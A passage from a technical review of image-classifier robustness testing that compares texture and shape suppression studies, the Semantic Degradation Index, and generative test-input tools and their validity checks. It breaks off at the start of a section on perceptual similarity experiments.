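- Local variance is the average variation in brightness within small windows, divided by its value in the original. If it falls from 200 to 80, the score is 0.4.
- High-frequency energy is the share of the image's Fourier energy in its finest waves, again divided by the original's value.
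- Edge similarity compares maps of the edges in the two images, location by location.
- Gradient correlation compares how brightness changes from pixel to pixel in the two images, horizontally and vertically.

The table gives average scores over 800 photographs. Those for grid distortion come from Jiang and colleagues and the others from Burgert and colleagues.

| Operator | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
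| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 |
| Patch shuffle, 6×6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 |
| Patch rotation, 6×6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.247 |
| Grid distortion | 0.811 | 0.817 | 0.223 | 0.015 |

Each operator mostly affects the cue it targets, but the operators differ greatly in strength. By these measures, the bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture, while patch shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling could simply mean that shuffling removed more of its target cue.

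Burgert and colleagues cap both texture scores at 1, so the scores can show that texture is missing but not that the operator added something new. Shuffling and rotation get perfect scores even though the seams between squares add sharp lines, which should raise high-frequency energy above its original level.

The shape measures are sensitive to an object's position as well as its shape. When Jiang and colleagues moved photographs sideways by five pixels, which doesn't change the object's shape, both shape scores fell substantially. A low score shows that edges are no longer where they were, but the object's shape may still be intact.

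### People and networks on the same 800 photographs

For their main experiment, Burgert and colleagues chose 50 ImageNet photographs for each of the 16 everyday categories. Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. Each person saw only one version of each photograph. They answered by clicking on a written category name or "not clear". The cue-conflict experiment had used silhouette icons instead of written names, which may have favoured shape.

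The table shows retained accuracy for people and for some of the 12 networks.

| Viewer | Shuffle, 3×3 | Shuffle, 6×6 | Bilateral filter | Greyscale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
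| EfficientNet, a CNN | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT, a ViT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP's ViT, trained with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mostly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. With a modern training procedure, the same architecture kept 62% of its accuracy without local shape, so CNNs are not inherently this dependent on it.

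Part of the gap between people and networks is due to the scoring. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, while people only had to choose that category. When Burgert and colleagues scored each network's top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50's score on the 6×6 shuffle rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%, about the same as people's.

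Another part is due to the seams. As a control, Burgert and colleagues shuffled a photograph, copied only the two-pixel-wide seams, and laid them over the original.

| Network | Grid | Seams only | Full shuffle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4×4 | 80.9% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8×8 | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 4×4 | 87.0% | 83.7% |
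| ResNet-50, modern training | 8×8 | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4×4 | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8×8 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

The seams don't explain the whole loss, since the full shuffle always lowers accuracy more. But on the 8×8 grid, both ResNet-50s lost almost half of their accuracy from the seams alone, with every part of the object still in place. On the 4×4 grid, the seams account for 13 of the 16 points that the modern ResNet-50 lost. The overlaid lines also interrupt the object's contours slightly, so some of this loss may still be due to shape. Even so, the 28% probably overstates how much the standard ResNet-50 relies on shape.

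Training can also prepare a network for shuffled images. CutMix, a common training method, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, so the network is trained on misplaced pieces and hard seams. Going by the training settings that Burgert and colleagues list, four networks were trained without CutMix, and these retained 22% to 42% on the 6×6 shuffle. Leaving aside CLIP, whose training was very different, the seven trained with CutMix retained 44% to 73%. The networks differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that CutMix is the cause. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between the changes made to images in training and those made in the tests may have influenced their results.

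The photographs were unusually easy to classify. Most were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so they probably contain strong versions of the cues that a ResNet-50 uses. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average retained accuracy was 62% under the bilateral filter and 24% under the 6×6 shuffle. Texture therefore matters considerably more when a network has to tell a leopard from a jaguar than when it only has to tell a cat from a truck. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than filtering did in 88% of the classes. Zebra, corn and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

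### Other ways to smooth and shuffle

Before either of these papers, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) had tested 43 classifiers with different operators in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*. They removed texture with edge-enhancing diffusion, which repeatedly spreads colour along edges but hardly at all across them. After 16,384 steps, an animal appears as smooth coloured areas with clear borders.

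One test removed shape by scattering 32 random points over the image and assigning each pixel to the nearest point, which divided the image into 32 irregular cells (a Voronoi diagram). It then filled each cell with a piece of the same shape from a random part of the photograph.

The table divides their accuracies on the altered images by those on the originals.

| Model | Texture removed | Shape removed |
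| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 23% | 79% |
| ResNet-101 | 33% | 86% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84% | 97% |
| ViT-B/16 | 70% | 94% |
| EVA-02 L, a ViT | 92% | 99% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 82% | 78% |

By this test, the older CNNs rely heavily on texture and very little on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found. The size of the pieces can't explain the difference, because the 32 cells average about 40 pixels across, slightly more than the squares of a 6×6 grid. The seams between the cells, unlike those in patch shuffle, don't form a regular grid. Random filling can also repeat an informative piece, whereas patch shuffle uses every piece exactly once.

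Heinert and colleagues compared three kinds of shuffling on the same photographs and models. Average accuracy was 85% with Voronoi cells, 69% with an 8×8 grid of squares, and 34% with diamonds about the same size as the squares. A tester who used only one kind could conclude that losing shape barely affects the models or that it affects them severely, depending on which kind they chose.

The choice of cells also affects how closely reliance appears to match preference. Heinert and colleagues ranked models by a shape score that combined each model's accuracies on the two kinds of altered image. The correlation between this ranking and the ranking by cue-conflict shape bias was 0.91 with Voronoi cells, 0.27 with squares and −0.30 with diamonds. They chose Voronoi cells after comparing the alternatives, partly because of the high correlation, so the 0.91 figure is weak evidence that conflict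 and suppression tests measure the same thing.

A simpler score, the average of the two retained accuracies, tracked the models' robustness to other kinds of damage, such as noise and reduced contrast, more closely. Its ranking of the models correlated with that robustness at 0.95, compared with 0.79 for cue-conflict shape bias. Some agreement was to be expected, because the other damage included blurring, which resembles the diffusion.

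These operators also work for segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel instead of the whole picture. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) applied both operators to near-infrared images from cars and found that models trained only on synthetic images relied more on texture.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained separate ResNet-50s on five medical datasets and five datasets of satellite and aerial photographs. The datasets have different numbers of classes, so guessing is right more often in some than in others. To allow for this, they adjusted retained accuracy for chance:

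adjusted retained accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

If accuracy on a two-class task falls from 90% to 50%, which is chance level, plain retained accuracy is 56% and chance-adjusted retained accuracy is 0%.

On everyday photographs, shuffling did the most harm, while filtering and greyscale did little. Losing colour was much more harmful on most of the medical datasets, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions, where colour can be part of the diagnosis. The chest X-rays were an exception because they have no colour. Texture suppression mattered for tissue slides and blood cells but hardly at all for retinal photographs and skin lesions.

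The retinal and skin results need caution because the networks' accuracy, averaged over classes, was only 44% and 54% to begin with. A network that has learned little can't lose much accuracy, and the adjustment can make small changes look large.

The satellite networks relied most on texture and were also sensitive to colour. Burgert and colleagues suggest that surface patterns define fields and residential areas more than outlines do. Scale may also contribute, because a house in an aerial photograph can be only a few pixels wide. A filter that would smooth a leopard's fur in a close-up may erase the house, so some of the measured reliance on texture could be reliance on small objects.

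These differences also depend on pretraining, so they are not fixed properties of satellite images. Satellite networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less performance when texture or colour was suppressed, and up to 7% more when shape was suppressed, than those without this pretraining.

### The Semantic Degradation Index

Jiang and colleagues object that we can't compare the damage from two operators unless they remove equal amounts of useful information. Blur is measured by its width and distortion by its displacement, with no obvious way to convert between the two. They solve this by measuring how much harder each operator makes it to separate the 16 categories.

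1. Shrink each unaltered photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and measure it with wavelets, which are small wave-like filters at several scales. The measurements cover the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths.
2. Compress the measurements to at most 512 numbers per image with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most.
3. Use linear discriminant analysis to find up to 15 directions that best separate the categories.
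4. Measure the altered photographs in the same way and place them in the same space.

Each image is now a point zᵢ. Let μₖ be the centre of category k, nₖ its number of images, and μ the centre of all the images. The separability J compares the spread between categories with the spread within them:

S_B = Σₖ nₖ ‖μₖ − μ‖²

S_W = Σₖ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖², where i runs over the images in category k

J = S_B / S_W

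The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is the proportion of separability that an operator removes:

SDI = 1 − J_cond / J_clean

Here J_clean is the value of J for the unaltered photographs and J_cond is its value for the altered ones. Suppose S_B is 400 and S_W is 100 for the unaltered photographs, so J_clean is 4. After blurring, the categories lie closer together and overlap more, with S_B at 240 and S_W at 120. J_cond is then 2, and the SDI is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. If blurring had halved every distance, both sums would have fallen to a quarter of their original values, J would still be 4 and the SDI would be 0.

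Jiang and colleagues applied Gaussian blur and grid distortion at many strengths to 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, and plotted retained accuracy against SDI. At similar SDI, all five CNNs retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion. They conclude that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, at least as these two operators define them.

### What reversed the result

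The reversal was present even without the index. The table shows retained accuracy at one representative setting per operator, chosen without matching the SDI.

| Model | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion | Greyscale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% | 87.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% | 94.1% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% | 90.4% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% | 95.4% |
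| Swin-B, a ViT | 79.5% | 84.2% | 96.9% |
| BEiTv2, a ViT | 86.6% | 87.2% | 98.8% |
| DeiT3, a ViT | 93.5% | 85.3% | 99.1% |
| ViT trained on ImageNet | 73.1% | 78.4% | 90.3% |
| CLIP's ViT | 85.2% | 85.9% | 95.1% |

Before matching, blur already hurt four of the five CNNs more than distortion did, and matching only added the fifth, EfficientNet. The change of operators is a better candidate explanation for the pattern, because Jiang and colleagues replaced both operators in Burgert and colleagues' main comparison.

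| Study and network | Texture operator | Retained | Shape operator | Retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burgert and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Bilateral filter | 80% | Patch shuffle, 6×6 | 28% |
| Heinert and colleagues, ResNet-101 | Edge-enhancing diffusion | 33% | Voronoi shuffle | 86% |
| Jiang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Gaussian blur | 64% | Grid distortion | 72% |

Gaussian blur removes more texture than the bilateral filter, and ResNet-50 did worse on the blurred images. Switching from patch shuffle to grid distortion had a much larger effect, raising retained accuracy from 28% to 72%. The distortion wasn't milder by the usual measures. Its gradient correlation was 0.015, compared with 0.147 for the shuffle, but it leaves no seams and keeps an animal's parts in order. The two ResNet-50s may also differ in training and scoring, so the size of the gap is only approximate.

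Burgert and colleagues' own data suggest the same if we measure damage by its effect on people's accuracy. People retained 97.9% of their accuracy with the bilateral filter and 96.5% with the 3×3 shuffle. Seven of the eight CNNs lost more accuracy with the filter than with this shuffle, although the difference for the standard ResNet-50 was less than four percentage points. The large effect of shape appears only with the 6×6 grid, which also reduced people's accuracy by about a quarter. People have preferences of their own, so they are not a neutral standard, but the comparison shows how much the conclusion depends on the grid.

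J_clean may be inflated because Jiang and colleagues calculated it from the same 800 unaltered photographs they used to fit the space. With up to 512 numbers per image and only 800 images, the fit can separate the categories partly by chance. Even if all 512 numbers were pure noise, an unconstrained fit would account for about 512/799, or 64%, of the variation in any set of labels. This corresponds to a J of about 0.64/0.36, or 1.8.

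J_clean is therefore probably too high. Almost any alteration will move the images away from the positions the method fitted the space to, so J can fall even if the categories are still as easy to recognise. The SDI may then count some mere changes in the measurements as lost category information.

The error may differ between the two operators. Grid distortion moves parts of the picture, and the wavelet measurements depend on position, which is the same objection Jiang and colleagues raise against the older shape measures. Blur leaves the broad layout of light and colour in place, which may be enough to separate airplanes against the sky from ovens in kitchens. A mild distortion could then have the same SDI as a severe blur, and the blur would naturally reduce a CNN's accuracy more. This would favour Jiang and colleagues' conclusion, but it is unclear whether it happened.

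An advantage of handcrafted measurements is that they don't come from any of the networks under test. Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation. This supports the choice of formula somewhat, but it supports the choice of space less if those measures use the same space. Fitting the space to one set of photographs and calculating J_clean and J_cond on another would remove the problem of chance separation.

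### Vision transformers retain more

In both papers, converting everyday photographs to greyscale usually reduced accuracy less than removing shape or texture, and most ViTs retained more accuracy than most CNNs. In Jiang and colleagues' representative tests, the ViTs retained an average of 84% of their accuracy under both blur and distortion, while the CNNs retained 68% under blur and 72% under distortion. Every ViT did better than every CNN under distortion, but the ViT trained on ImageNet did slightly worse than EfficientNet under blur. In Burgert and colleagues' 6×6 shuffle test, the plain ViT did about as well as the modern ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2.

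The ViTs' advantage under blur may be partly due to training. DeiT3 had the highest score, at 93.5%, but its training procedure applies greyscale, blur or an inversion of bright tones, chosen at random, to each image (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022, *DeiT III*), so about a third of its training images were blurred. Without DeiT3, the ViTs' average under blur falls from 84% to 81%, still well above the CNNs' 68%.

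Training can also close the gap between convolutional networks and transformers on shuffled images. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) trained a ConvNeXt on photographs that included patches from other photographs. As the number of shuffled pieces increased, this model's lead over an ordinary ConvNeXt grew to more than 20%, and it performed about as well as Swin, a transformer, throughout. A comparison of architectures would be more convincing if both kinds of network were trained on images altered in the same way.

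Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the difference extends to features that predict activity in the human brain. They used brain scans of eight people looking at natural photographs, and fitted a linear formula to predict each person's responses from a network's activations. They then gave the network blurred or distorted photographs, applied the same formula, and compared the predictions with the responses to the original photographs. The predictions got worse for both kinds of network, but less for the ViTs. The people never saw the altered photographs, so the test shows that the features useful for predicting brain activity changed less in the ViTs, but not that they change as human brain activity would.

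A network that keeps its accuracy after people have lost theirs may be excessively invariant. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) trained ViTs on photographs with shuffled or rotated patches that people could no longer recognise. The networks learned features that were useful for classification but made them less robust on other test sets. The results of a suppression test should therefore include people's accuracy at every strength used.

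### Separating the operator from the calibration

An experiment could settle why the two papers disagree by testing the same networks on the same photographs, altered with the papers' four main operators: the bilateral filter, Gaussian blur, patch shuffle and grid distortion. Testers would apply each operator at a range of strengths and compare each texture operator with each shape operator. They would make each comparison twice, once at the original papers' settings and once at equal SDI, with the index fitted to a separate set of photographs.

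The bilateral filter and the 6×6 shuffle are the most informative pair to compare. If shuffling does more damage at the original settings but filtering does more at equal SDI, calibration alone can reverse the result. If shuffling does more damage than filtering under both conditions, and blur does more than distortion under both, the choice of operator explains the disagreement. The tester should also repeat the matching using human accuracy instead of SDI, because a ranking that holds on only one of these scales could be due to the scale.

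## Tests with images edited by generative models

A generative model can make changes to a photograph that look real, such as putting a leopard in snow, whereas blurred and shuffled photographs look unlike anything a camera would take. The generated images may therefore reveal errors that a classifier would also make in use. However, the model may change more than the tester asked for, including the object that the label names.

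### A new image has no known label

In software testing, an oracle is any means of telling whether a program's output is correct. A tester can check a sorting program's output directly, but a newly generated image has no label until a person supplies one. Testers call this the oracle problem. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* that labeling by hand is slow and expensive.

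The usual answer is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs of two runs should be related. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies one to image search: the top results for an altered query should belong to the same category as the original query. For classifiers, *TestifAI* (2026) treats each small change that should preserve the label, such as a rotation, as a metamorphic relation. With D(x) and O(x) again standing for the model's and people's labels, and t for the edit, the rule is

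if O(t(x)) = O(x), then D(t(x)) should equal D(x)

The tester doesn't need to know the correct label, only that the edit didn't change it. But unless the original photograph has a label, comparing the model's predictions for the two images won't reveal a mistake it makes on both, such as labelling a leopard "jaguar" with and without snow.

A relation can also require the output to change, for example when an edit replaces the leopard with an elephant. The systems below all use relations that require the output to stay the same, so they can reveal excessive sensitivity but not excessive invariance.

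### From a photograph to a test result

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with a diffusion model. One of its examples starts from a photograph of a yellow bird.

1. A captioning model describes the photograph as "A yellow bird on a twig."
2. A language model reads the caption and the task, and lists what could change without affecting the label. Here it picks the colour.
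3. The language model suggests alternatives, such as blue and red.
4. It writes a new caption, "A blue bird on a twig."
5. A diffusion model paints a new image that fits the new caption and the edges of the original photograph.
6. The classifier labels the new image, and any label other than the original one counts as a failure.
7. People check a sample of the images to see whether the label still applies.

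The second step is risky because ImageNet has separate classes for goldfinches, robins and indigo buntings instead of a general bird class, and people tell these birds apart partly by colour. A blue goldfinch could pass for an indigo bunting, and a classifier that labelled it as one would arguably be right.

The fifth step redraws the entire picture from only its edges and caption, so the feather texture, the lighting and any background detail missing from the caption can change along with the colour.

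Baresi and colleagues took 25 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and made five variants of each, or 125,000 images in total.

| Network | Error on original images | Error on variants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 5.26% | 53.29% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.55% | 45.47% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.47% | 42.33% |

The average error rose about 15-fold, from 3.1% to 47.0%. That ratio depends heavily on the low starting error. ResNet-18 normally mislabels about 30% of ImageNet's validation photographs, so either the original images were unusually easy for it or the researchers counted errors differently.

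### Failures contain more than their share of bad images

Baresi and colleagues hired online workers to measure how often the variants kept their labels. Five workers judged each image, and a verdict required at least four to agree. The workers found that only 1 of 300 randomly chosen ImageNet variants had lost its label. But in a separate sample of 100 variants that ResNet-18 had misclassified, they judged only 82.7% valid.

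The second figure should be lower, because a variant that no longer matches its label will almost always count as a failure. If the leopard is no longer in the picture, a sensible classifier won't answer "leopard". Suppose 10 of 1,000 variants no longer match their labels and the classifier mislabels 10% of the other 990. The tester sees 99 real failures and about 10 false ones, so the mismatched variants make up 1% of all variants but about 9% of the failures.

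Now suppose a better classifier mislabels only 1% of the valid variants. It produces about 10 real failures and 10 false ones, so half of its failure count is wrong. If q is the share of bad images, e is the error rate on valid ones, and every bad image counts as a failure, the share of false failures is

q / (q + (1 − q)e)

This share grows as e shrinks, so raw failure counts are least reliable for the most accurate classifiers.

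But enrichment can't fully explain the difference between the two samples. ResNet-18 misclassified 53.29% of the variants. If 17.3% of those were invalid, at least 9.2% of all variants were invalid, and the random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 invalid images instead of 1. The raters may have applied a stricter standard to the misclassified images, since Baresi and colleagues mention two types of question. Either way, the rate of 1 in 300 is probably too low.

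Baresi and colleagues correct the average failure rate from 47.0% to 38.9% by multiplying it by 0.827. The correction removes the false failures but leaves the bad images in the total, and it applies ResNet-18's figure to all three networks. If 9.2% of the variants were bad and every network failed on all of them, the error rate on valid variants would still be high, at about 49% for ResNet-18 and 36% for ResNet-152.

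A valid label doesn't show that the edit caused the error, because a generated image may contain artefacts that people overlook but that affect the network. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that, since people recognised most of the images, many of the failures must be genuine. This argument is weak, because people also recognise adversarial examples without difficulty. Retraining ResNet-18 on the generated images greatly improved its accuracy on other generated images, but accuracy would also have improved if the network had only adapted to the generator's style.

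### Generators that search for failures

DILLEMA chooses its edits without using the classifier's outputs. Other systems use those outputs to search for an image that the classifier gets wrong. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, HyNeA, which starts from a generated image, such as one of a pizza, instead of a photograph. It then adjusts a small network attached to the diffusion model to shift the classifier's output towards a chosen wrong label while keeping the pixels close to those of the first image.

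On ten ImageNet classes, every image HyNeA produced fooled the classifier under test, usually within a few dozen attempts. This result shows that the search works, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier would fail in ordinary use. The tester also doesn't choose which property changes, so these images resemble adversarial examples more than controlled variants.

Weissl and colleagues asked people whether the original class was still present, and compared HyNeA with two older methods, Mimicry and GIFTbench. Mimicry uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), an earlier type of generator that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. GIFTbench uses a diffusion model.

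| Method | Label preserved | Realism, from 0 to 1 | Raters unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HyNeA | 78.7% | 0.750 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 46.3% | 0.438 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 28.7% | 0.388 | 7.5% |

Even with the best method, about a fifth of the apparent failures may come from faults in the test image. The numbers are rough because the study had only 20 usable responses, split between two sets of images. HyNeA's score comes from 20 images, and GIFTbench's from 4 images of pizzas and teddy bears. Raters agreed only modestly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34.

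One way to get fewer bad images is to restrict the generator. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, did this for a GAN by pulling each latent code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

The parameter ψ scales the distance of each value in the code from its average, so ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged, while ψ = 0.6 turns a value of 7 into 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5 if the average is 2. Codes near the average tend to give more typical images. For each image, the system then blended in the code of a rival class until the classifier's prediction changed. Two people judged 25 results per setting.

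| Dataset | Valid at ψ = 1 | Valid at ψ = 0.6 | Valid at ψ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 11 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 13 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

On MNIST, the share of valid images rose from 44% to 80%. With 25 images per setting, the 95% confidence intervals are about 27–63% and 61–91%, so restricting the generator probably helped. The gain on CIFAR-10 is only four images, and the drop between 0.6 and 0.5 on MNIST is only three, so either could easily be chance. The restriction also made the valid digits less varied, and the average perceptual distance between them fell from 0.194 to 0.152.

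The wording of the question matters here because the two raters saw each image with its original class and answered yes or no to whether it was a valid example. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 might pass as a 4 if raters are asked whether it is a 4, and as a 9 if they are asked whether it is a 9. Asking people to choose among all ten digits would be a stricter test, since this search targets images near the boundary between two classes.

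Failure rates can mislead even more when nobody checks the images. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four tools. DeepHunter and DeepFault alter existing pixels, while AdvGAN and SinVAD use generative networks. The table shows the tools' results on ImageNet. A lower LPIPS distance means the altered image is more like the original.

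| Tool | Originals with at least one failure | Generated images that failed | LPIPS distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SinVAD | 100% | 100% | 0.94 |
| DeepFault | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 |
| DeepHunter | 34.0% | 2.27% | 0.22 |
| AdvGAN | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 |

SinVAD got its perfect score by producing invalid images, some of them completely black. DeepHunter's two figures, 34% and 2%, differ because it makes many variants of each original, and only one of them has to fail for the original to count. A tester could report either figure from the same run, so a report should give both.

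Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that tools which cause more failures produce less natural images. This roughly fits the ImageNet results but not the MNIST results, where AdvGAN had both the highest failure rate (99.1%) and the lowest LPIPS distance (0.12).

### Automatic validity checks

People can't inspect 125,000 images, so researchers have tried to automate part of the inspection. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked with a company that inspects power-grid equipment for defects. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how its system would perform in Canadian weather. It used a diffusion model that follows editing instructions to add rain, fog and snow, each at three strengths.

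Of the 6,493 edited images on which two labellers agreed, 54.2% were valid. This is far below DILLEMA's 99.7%, but the standard was much stricter. Experts required each edit to preserve whether the insulator was cracked or intact, whereas DILLEMA's raters only had to recognise the object.

Ghobari and colleagues' checker, HiL-TV, compares each edited image with its original using 13 metrics, such as SSIM and differences in the features of a trained network. It works by active learning, in which a program alternates between making predictions and asking for more labels:

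1. People label some pairs of original and edited images as valid or invalid.
2. A simple classifier learns to predict those labels from the 13 numbers.
3. It labels the remaining pairs wherever its confidence is above a threshold.
4. People label a few of the pairs that are left, and the classifier trains again.

Accuracy averaged 97% over runs in which people labelled 25%, 50% or 75% of the pairs. To reach 99%, people had to label 43% of the power-grid pairs and 82.1% of the pairs in a second dataset, made from CIFAR-10 photographs. These accuracy figures count the hand-labelled pairs as correct. The program decided only 17.9% of the CIFAR-10 pairs, so a total error of 1% means about 5.6% of its own decisions were wrong.

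Invalid images that are wrongly accepted will again be concentrated among the failures. About 96.7% of the images that HiL-TV accepted were valid, so 1,000 accepted images would include about 33 invalid ones. A classifier that mislabels 5% of the valid images would produce about 48 real failures and up to 33 false ones. An automatic filter can reduce the number of images to inspect, but people should still look at the failures.

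Filters can also bias a result in the other direction by removing valid images that are merely difficult. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated images with graded amounts of snow, fog and other changes, and compared two filters on images that people had labelled. A filter that used only CLIP, which compares images with text, removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. Their own filter, which also compared each edited image with its unedited version, removed 88% of the bad images and 12% of the good ones. ResNet-50 seemed more robust than it was with the CLIP filter, which removed many of the hard images, and less robust than it was without any filter.

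### Adversarial training and larger changes

*Investigating Distributional Robustness* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether resistance to tiny pixel changes carries over to visible changes. It used BigGAN, a generator that builds an image through a series of layers. The early layers mostly control objects and their shapes, and the late layers control fine texture. The researchers altered the activations in chosen layers, allowing larger and larger changes until the classifier gave a wrong label they had picked at random.

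The table shows the average size of change needed, so a higher number means a more robust classifier. Sizes can be compared only within a column.

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (Engstrom) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained ("Fast") | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
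| EfficientNet-B4 | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

When only the early layers changed, the adversarially trained networks failed under changes about a third as large as those the ordinary ResNet-50 withstood. Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine texture, so it relies more on large-scale features, which can also be unreliable.

The paper's abstract calls adversarial training "counterproductive" for this kind of robustness, which is too broad because the harm was limited to coarse changes. When changes were confined to the last six layers, the adversarially trained networks withstood changes at least 13 times as large as the ordinary ResNet-50 did, and when every layer could change, more than 8 times as large. A labeller who didn't know the study's purpose removed images that no longer showed the original class, so mislabelled images are unlikely to explain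 the result, although this check depends on one person's judgment.

### Finding out what else changed

Generative edits usually look more realistic than textures synthesised to match a reference's statistics, which often look artificial. With a synthesised texture, however, the tester can measure exactly which statistics match and how closely, whereas the caption for a generative edit specifies only the intended change. An edit that adds snow to a photograph of a leopard might also make the coat paler, soften the shadows or hide the paws. If the classifier then fails, the snow or any of these other changes could be the cause.

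Small details are especially likely to disappear. When Baresi and colleagues edited street scenes, raters found the road preserved in almost every image but pedestrians in only 11 of 13. Weissl and colleagues tried to measure side effects on generated faces, using a classifier that predicts 40 attributes, such as glasses or a smile. Reversing its answer for one attribute also reversed an average of 11% of the others, or about four. But the measurement came from the classifier under test, so it can't show whether the faces changed or only the classifier's answers did.

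The simplest control is to run the generator without the edit. For the blue bird, this means generating an image from the original edges and caption, "A yellow bird on a twig." If the classifier gets this image wrong too, the colour change didn't cause the error. The control matters because classifiers make many errors on generated images even without an edit. Dünkel and colleagues found that ResNet-50 correctly labelled 68% of unedited images from Stable Diffusion, and 74% after they adapted the prompts to resemble ImageNet more closely.

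Graded edits give more information than a single before-and-after pair. Dünkel and colleagues trained a small set of extra parameters for each combination of class and change, such as snow. Multiplying these parameters by a scale s makes the snow lighter or heavier, and leaving them out of the early denoising steps keeps the layout similar. The failure point is the smallest s at which the classifier gives a wrong label. A tester can measure the animal's outline, colours and texture statistics at each value of s. If the rosettes on its coat start to fade at about the same value as the classifier fails, snow isn't the only possible cause of the failure.

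Graded edits also make comparisons between models fairer. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 kinds of change and found that the ranking of models could depend on the kind of change and its strength. A test with only one level of snow could therefore favour a model that does worse in heavier snow.

A tester could separate the animal's effect from the background's by pasting the original leopard into the snowy scene and the edited leopard into the original scene. If only the edited leopard causes errors, the generator probably damaged the animal. Pasting leaves seams, so the tester should also paste the original leopard back into its own photograph to check that the seams alone don't change the label.

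Raters can also help find side effects if the tester asks them to list every difference they see between the two images before telling them which difference was intended. The yes-or-no question about the label would not reveal that a leopard has lost its rosettes, because the animal is still a leopard.

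## When images look alike to people but not to a model

If people can't tell two images apart but a classifier labels one "leopard" and the other "teapot", the classifier is excessively sensitive. Recording the labels is easy, but establishing that the images look alike is harder because people's judgments depend on how long they look, where they look and what they have to decide. Many testers therefore skip the human experiment and use a perceptual metric, a formula or network that estimates how similar two images look. Even a metric that accurately predicts how people judge ordinary distortions may not show that a change will alter a classifier's answer.

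### Asking people

The usual experiment is an odd-one-out task. An observer sees three images, two of one kind and one of another, and has to pick the odd one. This is a forced choice, so a cautious observer can't simply report that everything looks the same. Someone who sees no difference will be right a third of the time. If an observer sees the difference on a proportion g of trials and guesses on the rest, then

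accuracy = g + (1 − g)/3

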